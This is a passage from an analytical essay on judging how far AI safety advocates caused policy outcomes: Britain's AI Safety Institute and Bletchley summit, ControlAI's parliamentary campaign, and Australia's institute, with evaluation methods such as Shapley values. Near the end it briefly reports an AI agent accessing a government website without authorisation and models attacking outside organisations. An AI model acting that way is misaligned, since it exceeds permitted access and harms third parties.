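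This is a fairly modest claim. Mayne thought it was often impossible or meaningless to ask how far a programme had caused an outcome, and preferred to ask whether one could reasonably conclude that it had made a difference. The think tank could meet all four conditions even if, without it, the government would have used a rival's plan.

Mayne also distinguished between results that a programme controls, those it influences directly and those it influences only indirectly. A think tank controls what it publishes and can directly influence the officials it meets, but it influences an AI company's safeguards only indirectly, through several other organisations. An evaluator of a vaccination programme may only need to confirm that people received the vaccine, because earlier programmes have shown that it makes them immune. Nobody has established a similar link between AI policy papers and public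 safety, so a count of papers or meetings is very weak evidence of impact.

Evaluators can combine the two methods by using process tracing to test individual links in the theory of change. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) tried this on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' performance at school and found the combination preferable to either method alone.

### Comparing countries

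A comparison between countries might seem to offer more direct evidence of what would have happened without a campaign. The simplest version, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a place that had a programme (A) with the change over the same period in a place that did not (B):

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

In a hypothetical example, country A has an active national safety community and country B has none. The number of government specialists who test AI models rises from 2 to 40 in A and from 1 to 25 in B. A gained 38 and B gained 24, so the method's estimate of the safety community's effect is the difference, 14 specialists. This is correct only if A would have gained 24 without its safety community. To judge whether that assumption is plausible, researchers normally check whether the numbers in the two countries moved in parallel beforehand.

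Copying makes the estimate too low. If B hired 20 of its specialists to imitate A, it would have gained only 4 otherwise. The safety community's true effect in A was then 34 specialists, and it also indirectly added 20 in B. The UK government calls this kind of problem contamination, and it is serious for AI safety institutes because several countries opened theirs after seeing Britain do so.

A shared shock can push the estimate the other way. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave governments everywhere a new reason to worry about AI. The subtraction would remove this effect if it were equal in A and B, but it was probably larger in countries that already had AI companies, strong universities and officials who understood the subject. Those countries also tend to have the largest safety communities, so the estimate of the campaigners' effect would include part of ChatGPT's effect.

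When no single country is a good match, researchers can combine several into a comparison, a method called synthetic control. The UK government's annex gives the example of a tobacco control programme in California. Researchers made a weighted average of other American states that matched California's cigarette sales per person between 1970 and 1988. After the programme began, sales fell faster in the real California than in this "synthetic California", and the gap was the programme's estimated effect.

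The researchers had almost two decades of cigarette data for finding the right weights. No country had an AI safety institute before November 2023, so any mixture of other countries, such as 60 per cent Canada and 40 per cent France, would match Britain's record up to then perfectly. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the past data which mixture best predicts what Britain would have done next.

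The small number of countries is another obstacle. Suppose a researcher compared Britain with nine similar countries and found that Britain had changed the most. Even if its safety community had no effect, and each country was equally likely to change the most, Britain would have a one in ten chance of ranking first.

Comparisons work better with people than with countries, because there are more people to compare. A campaign could list 300 members of parliament and randomly choose 150 to approach in spring, leaving the rest until autumn. If many more of the spring group had signed the campaign's statement by summer, the approach would almost certainly be the reason, unless members of the two groups had influenced each other. However, this experiment would measure signatures, which may never lead to a law.

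Befani (2016) reports in *Clearing the fog* a broad consensus that the usual estimates of net effect cannot capture the many causes of a policy change. She proposes that evaluators ask instead whether a clearly defined process of change took place. That question is easier to answer, but a donor choosing between two think tanks also needs to know what each would achieve with the money. An account of the process can inform a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but the donor still has to make that guess.

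### Dividing the credit

Dividing credit would be hard even for a researcher who knew exactly what would have happened without each participant. Suppose the government will create a testing body if the prime minister is willing and at least one expert group has a plan ready. The prime minister is willing, and groups A and B both have good plans ready.

Without a willing prime minister, there would have been no testing body. If group A had not existed, the government would have used group B's plan, and vice versa. Judging each group by what would have changed without it therefore gives neither any credit, even though at least one of them was needed.

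The Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to share out the whole result. It imagines the participants arriving one at a time and gives the credit to the one whose arrival makes the result possible. It then averages over all the orders in which they could arrive. Three participants can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Participant who completes the result |
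|---|---|
| Prime minister, A, B | A |
| Prime minister, B, A | B |
| A, prime minister, B | Prime minister |
| A, B, prime minister | Prime minister |
| B, prime minister, A | Prime minister |
| B, A, prime minister | Prime minister |

The prime minister completes the result in four of the six orders and each group completes it in one, so the prime minister gets 2/3 of the credit and each group gets 1/6.

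The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit for something that has already happened, especially if several donors are reporting their achievements to the public, because it prevents their claims from adding up to more than the whole result. If A alone had written a plan, both A and the prime minister would have been essential, and each could claim 100 per cent by the removal measure. The Shapley value would give them half each.

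It can be a bad guide to the next grant, though. Suppose the testing body would be worth £6 million to the public, and a donor is considering a £500,000 grant to A. If B will certainly produce a good plan anyway, the grant achieves nothing, even though A's share of 1/6, worth £1 million, seems to justify it.

A donor making this decision needs the expected difference that the grant would make. If r is the chance that the prime minister is willing and q is the chance that B produces a plan without the grant, and the two are independent, then funding A raises the chance of a testing body by

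r × (1 − q)

With r at 0.5 and q at 0.7, the gain is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Fifteen per cent of £6 million is £900,000, so in this case the grant would be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that A needs the grant to write its plan.

When separate donors fund A and B, they should discuss what they intend to fund. If each assumes that the other will pay, each may conclude that its own grant is worthless, and the government will end up with no plan. The donors should jointly compare the outcomes with no plan, one plan and two plans.

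Shapley values also depend on who is included. If a third group had an equally good plan, the prime minister's share would rise to 3/4 and each group's would fall to 1/12, even though the government's decision would be the same. The researcher must also know what every combination of participants would have achieved. Ten participants form more than 1,000 combinations, and she could only guess the results for most of them.

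### Biases in the evidence

Most evidence about who influenced a policy comes from people with an interest in the answer. Campaigners want donors to think their work succeeded, and donors want to think they chose well. Ministers may prefer to present an idea as their own, or may thank a campaign to please its supporters.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author shows how this can affect even an open attempt at evaluation. They compared the campaign group ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. With about three staff working on parliament, ControlAI had persuaded 125 British politicians in 16 months to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 politicians. They conclude that giving more money to ControlAI's work with lawmakers would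 be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

The authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The post discloses this and invites criticism, which helps readers judge it but does not remove the bias. More importantly, the post's figures measure how fast ControlAI collected signatures. The authors say it remains to be seen whether this support will produce a law, and a claim about extinction risk requires several further steps.

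#### Failures that nobody counts

The post compares ControlAI with well-known and relatively successful campaigns. If anything, this makes ControlAI's speed look more impressive. But a donor also needs to know how often campaigns collect a hundred signatures and then achieve nothing, which a list of successes cannot show. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted or succeeded is called survivorship bias.

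Survivorship bias can make groups look influential when they had no effect. Suppose 20 groups each make one proposal, and each proposal has an independent 10 per cent chance of being adopted for reasons unrelated to the group's work. On average, two proposals will become policy, and the chance that at least one will is about 88 per cent. The groups behind the adopted proposals can tell a convincing story about their success, while the others probably won't publish anything about their failure.

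One remedy is for a group to publish its full list of proposals at the start of the year and report on all of them at the end. The UK government similarly recommends publishing the questions and methods of its own evaluations before collecting any data. The group could also state in advance what it expects the government to do without its campaign, so that it can't lower this estimate after a success.

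#### Influence that nobody can see

Much political influence is private. An adviser may change a minister's mind in a conversation that neither of them mentions, and groups that promise officials confidentiality cannot publish the best evidence of their influence. Public records therefore favour those who campaign openly, and they also miss much of the opposition. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, but found no data on meetings with special advisers or on informal contacts.

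Under the Bayesian formula, a lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that a private conversation did not cause a decision. The chance that such evidence would appear might be 5 per cent if the conversation caused the decision and 2 per cent if it did not. Finding none would then lower the probability of the claim from 50 per cent to about 49. The lack of evidence is therefore not a fair reason to dismiss a group's claim, but it should not earn the group any credit either. A claim that no possible evidence could contradict should barely change a donor's view.

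### Counting a gain in time

Campaigners may also claim credit for a whole policy when they only made it happen sooner. If a government creates a testing body in 2024 and would otherwise have created the same one in 2026, the campaign added two years of testing but did not cause the testing that takes place in 2030.

To count the gain, a researcher can estimate the value of the policy in each year with the campaign, subtract its value in that year without the campaign, and add up the differences. If the policy is worth the same amount every year, this simplifies to

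gain = value per year × years gained

A new institute usually takes time to become useful. Suppose it produces one unit of benefit in its first year, two in its second and three in every year after that. Starting a year early makes the following difference:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the campaign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Without it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

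The total gain is three units. The institute produced one in the extra year and the other two over the next two years, because starting early had given it more experience. The gain would be smaller if the early version was badly designed, or if the later version could have learned from other countries' mistakes.

Starting testing a year earlier may also matter most if a dangerous model appears, or a criminal finds a flaw, during the year that would otherwise have had no testing.

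The date on which the government would have acted anyway is always uncertain, so the researcher should consider several possibilities. Imagine a 50 per cent chance that the institute would have opened one year later, a 30 per cent chance that it would have opened three years later, and a 20 per cent chance that it would not have opened in the next ten years. Over those ten years, the expected gain is

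(0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 10) = 3.4 years

A campaign that claimed credit for all ten years would overstate its effect almost threefold. More than half of the 3.4 years comes from the possibility that the institute would not have opened at all, which is also the hardest possibility to check. If the researcher put the chance of that at 5 per cent and the chance of a one-year delay at 65 per cent, the expected gain would fall to about two years.

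Statisticians can estimate such delays from data when there are enough cases. The UK government's annex describes "timing of events" models, which researchers have used to study whether cutting unemployed people's benefits makes them find work sooner. The models require people to have their benefits cut at different times, and they assume that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the cut. A handful of governments would provide far too few cases, and ministers often act in anticipation of a campaign or a summit.

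For AI policy, the best evidence would be documents from before the campaign succeeded. A departmental timetable that already listed the new institute for the following year would suggest that the campaign brought the institute forward by about one year. A minister's written decision to reject the institute, followed by a reversal after the campaign, would suggest that the campaign had a much larger effect. Interviews after the event are less reliable, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember the outcome as more inevitable than it was.

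## What did the safety communities in Britain and Australia cause?

Britain's safety community probably helped steer a new government taskforce towards the most extreme risks from AI, and it supplied many of the taskforce's staff. It is less clear that the community caused the Bletchley summit, since the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had his own reasons for holding one. In Australia, advocates may have helped bring about an institute, but the example of allied governments could also explain the decision.

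### Britain between March and November 2023

In March 2023 the British government did not treat extreme AI risk as urgent. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper setting out its plans, mentions existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or suffers some comparably permanent disaster) only once, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. The mention is in a box about a proposed central team that would watch for dangers no single regulator covered. The same box says that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating a certain degree of risk. The paper came out on 29 March, as Nuthi noted in *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023). By early November the government had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI and opened an institute to test for them.

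| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper mentions existential risk once |
| April | Government commits £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | More than 350 scientists and industry leaders call the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| June | Sunak announces the summit and the companies' promise of access to their models; Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
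| 7 September | Taskforce reports that its mission is to evaluate risk at the frontier |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit; the taskforce becomes AISI |

The £100 million for the taskforce came before the alarm about AI risk. The UK government's statement on the May meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), connects the taskforce with safety, but also with Sunak's ambitions to advance Britain's AI capability and improve public services. The government's press release on Hogarth's appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first but still referred to seizing "extraordinary opportunities". By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was describing itself as a research team for evaluating risk. The £100 million therefore needs less explanation than the later decisions to make the taskforce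 mainly a testing body and to hold a summit about safety.

Four causes are plausible, and process tracing can test each against the evidence. More than one may have been necessary.

### The shock of ChatGPT

Ministers and officials cited the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and other governments acted at about the same time, as we would expect if the release was the main cause. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, opened the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for AISI by calling the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The United States and Japan had both appointed heads for their own institutes by February 2024, although they may have been copying Britain rather than reacting to ChatGPT.

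Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, explained this more fully to MPs on 8 November 2023, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times that investment, and said that even their makers could not predict what those models would be able to do. He described the summer of 2023 as the calm before the storm, which was why Sunak wanted a summit quickly.

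The main problem with this explanation is the white paper. It came out four months after ChatGPT, which gave officials plenty of time to notice the product, but it gave existential risk only part of one sentence. ChatGPT made it very likely that Britain would do something about AI in 2023, but something else must have drawn the government's attention to the most extreme risks.

### Warnings from scientists and company heads

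The one-sentence statement of 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. A day later, in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023), Hayward contrasted it with a British government he described as "keenly light touch".

Some observers thought the warnings changed Sunak's mind. Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the media law blog Inforrm that claims about an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that policymakers were in "a state of panic" over the statement when Sunak announced the summit in June. Sunak told a technology conference that month that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks.

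The dates fit less well than these accounts suggest. According to a government statement published the same day, Sunak and the company heads discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" at their meeting on 24 May. The public warning came six days later, so it cannot have started the change, though it may still have made a summit easier to justify.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) goes further, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to a summit planned for November and got each to agree to give his government access to new models before release. If this is right, he was already planning the summit in May. But the sources also said he asked the three men why they had signed a declaration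 comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which sounds like the statement that was not published until the following week. He may have seen the text early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. Clifford said only that Sunak decided on the summit "in the summer".

Private warnings could have mattered more than public ones. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the May meeting, and Sunak told the newspaper that the pace of progress had been "surprising even to them". His later recollections need some caution because Anthropic's chief executive was one of the three visitors. In 2025 Sunak asked ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, about taking a paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic, according to its *Business appointment application* (2025). If Sunak raised the risks himself, he had learned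 about them before the meeting, and it would help a great deal to know who briefed him.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the public statement. If the statement influenced Sunak, some of the credit belongs to the safety community, mostly to its American members.

### Sunak's wish for a world role

Sunak acted as you would expect of a prime minister who wanted international standing. He chose something visible, quick and easy to associate with himself, and he talked a lot about leadership. The May statement called Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion", and in announcing the summit he said that Britain would work with its allies to "lead the way", according to DIGIT, a technology news site. O'Malley's *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?* (2023) called the meeting Sunak's "brainchild", meant to make Britain a major player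 in AI and give him a legacy. Afterwards Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on Musk's social media platform, which the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* said might seem to devalue his office.

Britain also had an economic motive. Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome shortly before the summit that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the world's top AI companies. The white paper had also referred to "building our influence in AI", so the government wanted influence before it became interested in extreme risk.

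Sunak's ambition explains why he held a summit better than it explains why the summit was about safety. He could have hosted a meeting about AI and economic growth, which is closer to what France and India did later. However, Clifford told MPs that although the G7, the United Nations and the OECD were all discussing AI, no international meeting had yet made safety its main subject. A leader looking for an unclaimed topic might have chosen safety without much help, but he would still have needed people who could explain it and write an agenda.

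Ambition also helps to explain the institute. In a speech the week before Bletchley, Sunak said Britain was well placed to create the world's first safety institute because the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" (transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). On this account, the institute was a way to use access Britain already had.

### Advice and people from the safety community

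If the safety community helped cause a policy, its proposals should predate the decision, officials should have known about those proposals, and the policy should contain features that few others were asking for.

Britain's safety community had policy proposals before ChatGPT was released. In June 2021, 17 months earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published "Future Proof", co-written by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. According to Prospect magazine, the report described small changes that would make Britain more resilient to AI, engineered pandemics and other extreme dangers. The government also heard from such groups in 2023. A researcher quoted by CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the white paper's single mention of existential risk encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on its new risk team. In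 its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR praised parts of the white paper and noted that, among other developments, concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March.

But the white paper also fits this explanation poorly. Nearly two years after "Future Proof", the government only mentioned the subject and promised to monitor it. If advice had been enough to change policy, it should have had more effect by then. Whatever changed the prime minister's priorities mostly happened in the eight weeks between 29 March and 24 May.

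Individuals inside the government may have mattered more than written advice. Nitarshan Rajkumar was at first the taskforce's only AI researcher. When he left the civil service in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years "creating the AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Summit, AI Research Resource, and more", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in building AI expertise in government, and Hogarth said Rajkumar had done an "extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Both men were in a position to know, but farewell messages tend to be generous. Rajkumar may also have carried out Sunak's plans without having persuaded him to adopt them.

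Hogarth is a similar case. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) describes him as an investor in more than 50 AI companies who had become "quite uncomfortable" about what he saw there. In April 2023 his widely read Financial Times article called for a slower race to "God-like AI", and two months later he was running the taskforce. The government showed by choosing him that it wanted extreme risk taken seriously, but it is less clear that his article was the reason.

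The evidence is much better after June. The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. It worked with ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, according to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a post from autumn 2023. Some of these groups specialised in testing models for dangerous abilities, which became AISI's main activity. The summit's first day had four discussions of risk, on misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and the effects of AI on society. Few people outside the safety community were raising loss of control in 2023, so its place on the agenda is fairly strong evidence of the community's influence.

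The companies influenced the design as well. According to TIME, British negotiators first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because these would have allowed deeper tests. The companies regarded handing over the weights, their most valuable property, as out of the question. The government dropped the request partly to keep the companies cooperative and partly because a chat interface turned out to be enough for the tests it wanted. Officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The government was also worried that company staff might watch the tests, and as a compromise the companies agreed not to keep logs of them.

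Probably none of this would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT, and without Sunak's ambition Britain might well have had a taskforce but no summit. He could still have held an AI summit if there had been no safety community, but the agenda would probably have been milder, and more of the £100 million might have gone on building or using AI rather than testing it.

### Did a small network have too much influence?

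Critics saw much of the same evidence as a sign of capture. In October 2023 The Citizens (2023), a campaigning journalism group, said the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" with large technology companies and the government. It also objected that several members were effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Byline Times published the investigation as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Laurie Clarke made a related argument in Politico's "How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" (2023). Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) claimed that money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried had bought respectability for fringe beliefs, and that "the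 weirdos have captured Westminster".

The accusation about personal interests was reasonable to raise, and Hogarth is the obvious case to test it against. He was an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies his team would examine. The New York Times reports that he sold his stake after joining, and that Anthropic could soon be worth US$900 billion, compared with about US$4 billion at the start of 2023. The sale turned out to cost him a great deal of money and removed his financial interest, but it could not remove his friendships or the assumptions he had picked up as an investor.

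The claim about donors' money is harder to establish. Donations had helped build some of the organisations that advised or worked with the taskforce, so without that money the government would have had fewer experts to choose from. But most of the known work by these organisations came after Sunak had chosen his direction. A critic would need to show that a funded group changed a particular decision. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, has mainly answered such accusations in the United States. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it explained its motives but not how much influence its money had. It said that AI posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that it supported non-partisan work to manage them.

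The most substantial objection is that other harms got less attention. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that in 2023 fears about existential risk often drew attention away from a long list of material harms from corporate control of AI, and distracted governments from enforcing existing laws. Only one of the four Bletchley discussions of risk was about AI's wider effects on society. Clifford, replying to this kind of criticism before MPs, rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks and said the organisers counted bias as a safety risk.

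Observers disagreed about the summit's focus. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that it was primarily concerned with existential risks. The *Update* post, whose writer was preparing work for Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, complained that the plans did not mention existential risk at all. This complaint counts somewhat against the idea that the network controlled the agenda, though people who get most of what they want often still complain about the rest.

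The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defended the summit as "a very good idea" because it brought governments and companies together to manage the risks of AI. The critics could accept this and still object to how a few advisers came to choose the subject, since the network could have had too much say even if it was right about the danger.

The safety community and its critics both have reason to exaggerate the community's influence. Claiming a large effect helps the community please donors and gives critics a better story. Their agreement that the community transformed British policy is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

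By 2025 industry had far more contact with ministers than others did. lgonza and a co-author found records of 314 meetings about AI between technology department ministers and industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Industry voices outnumbered others there by almost nine to one, and Google alone had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices. Meetings are a crude measure of influence, and there is no matching count for 2023. But any special access the safety community had at the time of the Bletchley summit does not seem to have lasted.

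### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Cause and effect is easier to establish for its work in Parliament than for the events of 2023, because the group began in December 2024 with no contacts there. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, which notes experts' warnings about extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, and the other 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

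ControlAI held more than 160 meetings. About 48 per cent of the politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. Emails from members of the public apparently produced only five to ten signatures. These figures come from lgonza and a co-author, whose ties to ControlAI call for some caution. Even so, it is hard to think of another cause for most of the signatures, since politicians rarely sign a statement unless asked.

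The comparison with other campaigns is less impressive than the headline figures. The climate campaign Zero Hour concentrated on the House of Commons, where 192 of its 246 supporters sat. The following rates count only MPs and are calculated from the post's figures.

| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
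| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI therefore recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour. Its faster overall pace came from members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures.

The campaigns at the bottom of the table had large advantages. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership, had the support of 61 per cent of the public before it launched, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which wanted a climate law, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and it counted signatures on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits an MP to very little. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and most politicians had never considered its subject. lgonza and a co-author reasonably give it credit for this, but they also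 estimate that Zero Hour had only one or two staff for the same work, along with volunteers and more than 75,000 registered supporters.

#### From signatures to law

ControlAI still has far to go to match the Big Ask. A climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it two years later. The King's Speech of May 2026, about 17 months into ControlAI's campaign, did not include an AI bill.

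Britain's safety community has got Parliament to discuss superintelligence and extinction risk. The House of Lords has held two debates on the subject. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, tabled an amendment to the government's cyber bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened national security, critical infrastructure or many lives. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by May, and by September the government had rejected a "kill switch" for AI models.

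ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but do not write government bills. The post found about one meeting between the group and a minister, and none at the technology department, although ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office. Backbench support may also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network's caucus once had more than 130 MPs but had 49 after the 2024 election.

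The post concludes that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, but this depends on assumptions that signature counts cannot support. More signatures would have to make a law more likely, the law would have to work on developers that are mostly foreign, and the danger would have to be large enough for the change to matter. A reader who thinks governments ignore backbenchers could accept every figure in the post and still reject its conclusion.

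### Australia

Supporters of Australia's AI safety community say that until shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Australian government wanted faster AI development for economic gain, took some interest in near-term ethical questions and was almost hostile to AI safety. They feared that Australia would slow down international work on safety. After the summit, they thought their efforts might have influenced how Australia acted there, but accepted that it was hard to estimate what would have happened without them.

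Australia's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration is very weak evidence that Australian campaigners had influence, because Clifford told MPs that all 28 countries attending had signed. Even China signed, despite having no close security ties with Britain, so Australia would almost certainly have signed without any campaign. Australia was also among the allies that agreed at Bletchley on government testing of new models. Britain had chosen that group for its shared values and security cooperation, so Australia's inclusion is also little evidence of the campaigners' influence.

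Australia's institute is a better test of the safety community's influence, because the government has to fund and staff it. Australia joined the international network of institutes in November 2024 but announced its own only in late 2025. If the safety community persuaded ministers, there should be evidence of proposals and meetings, and a reason for the timing. The institute should be fairly small and set up under foreign influence if ministers were mainly keeping up with allies.

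There is some evidence of foreign influence. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, according to The New York Times. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, helped to organise the visit and told the newspaper that AISI had become a template for other countries. The article does not give the month of the visit, so Leung may have arrived after the decision, when she could only have advised on the details. If the visit did matter, the think tank and AISI should share the credit.

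The budget also fits better with a government that wanted to keep up with allies than with one convinced of a catastrophic danger, because A$29.9 million over four years is only about A$7.5 million a year. But new bodies often start small, and a government can believe in a danger while hoping that richer countries will pay to study it.

However, Australia spent about a year in a network of institutes without having one, so diplomatic embarrassment was evidently not enough to produce quick action. Local advocacy is a reasonable candidate for what made ministers act in late 2025. The best evidence would be dated advice to ministers from that year, which would support this explanation if it cited an advocate's proposal and weaken it if it mentioned only what Britain and other allies expected.

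Australia's November 2026 proposal for a regulator is even harder to attribute to the safety community. By then an OpenAI agent had accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation, and several developers had admitted that their models had attacked outside organisations. Advocates may have had a suitable proposal ready, but these incidents were much more obvious reasons for ministers to want one.

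### Japan and Singapore as a check

A government can set up a competent institute without a large safety community at home. Japan and Singapore both have institutes, yet both seem to have far fewer campaigners and donors focused on AI catastrophe than Britain does. Japan appointed a head for its institute within about three months of the Bletchley summit, well before Australia announced an institute. Singapore's institute has helped lead all three of the international network's joint tests.

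This somewhat weakens the claim about Australia. If Britain's example was enough for Japan and Singapore, it might have been enough for Australia too, perhaps a year or two later. It doesn't weaken the claim about Britain in the same way, because Britain had to invent the institution, while Japan and Singapore had a model to copy and a network to join. If British advocates helped create AISI, they may even deserve a little credit for the institutes in Japan and Singapore.

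A safety community may also affect what an institute does more than whether it exists. In the joint tests, Singapore led the work on languages, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led on cybersecurity. AISI also studies loss of control, the subject that Britain's safety community had pressed. This fits the idea that a community influences which risks an institute studies, but two countries are a very small sample, and governments may instead divide the work according to their needs and skills. A stronger check would be to count the safety specialists in each country before November 2023 and compare those numbers with how much each institute spends on extreme risks.

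### How strong is each claim?

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each claim is to be true, not shares of the credit. Another reader of the same evidence could reasonably differ by 20 points on several of them.

| Claim | Confidence | Evidence that would change it most |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's safety community influenced what AISI tests | 95% | Plans for the same tests from before its members arrived |
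| It helped to turn the taskforce from a mixed purpose towards extreme risk | 80% | The taskforce's original instructions of April 2023 |
| It helped to make extreme risk the main subject at Bletchley | 75% | Early drafts of the summit agenda |
| Without it, Sunak would not have held an AI summit in 2023 | 20% | Briefings he received before 24 May 2023 |
| Without it, Britain would have had no government body testing frontier models by the end of 2024 | 30% | Treasury or departmental plans from early 2023 |
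| ControlAI caused most of the 125 signatures | 95% | Signatories saying that another group had persuaded them |
| ControlAI's signatures had changed British law by December 2026 | Under 1% | None is likely, since Parliament has passed no such law |
| Australia's safety community caused Australia to endorse the Bletchley Declaration | 5% | A recorded plan to refuse |
| It caused Australia to set up an institute, or to do so sooner | 45% | Advice to ministers from 2025 |

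The least certain judgements about Britain depend on what Sunak heard in April and May 2023. Government departments normally pass their records to the National Archives after 20 years, so the best evidence may not be available until 2043 unless someone who was there publishes an account with documents.

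## Can the reduction in risk be given a number?

A calculation of how much risk an AI safety institute removes is easy to do but depends mostly on guesses. Without absurd inputs, a simple model of testing can give a reduction of anywhere from 0.024 to 23 per cent of a risk. There seems to be no published estimate of how far any national institute has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### Why the last link is the hardest

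Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI repaired a safeguard, but nobody can tell how many attacks the repair prevented. A criminal who fails to get help from ChatGPT may give up, try another model or find the information elsewhere, and no database records which of these happens.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written for the charity assessor SoGive, reviews ten ways of judging efforts to reduce existential risk. It rules out randomised trials because nobody can run several copies of the world with a different policy in each. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much either, because catastrophes are rare with or without an institute.

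People also disagree about how large the risk was to begin with. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The Stanford economist Charles Jones cites this survey in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) but assumes a risk of only 0 to 2 per cent in his main simulations. NunoSempere uses 7 to 30 per cent for existential risk from all causes over roughly the next century.

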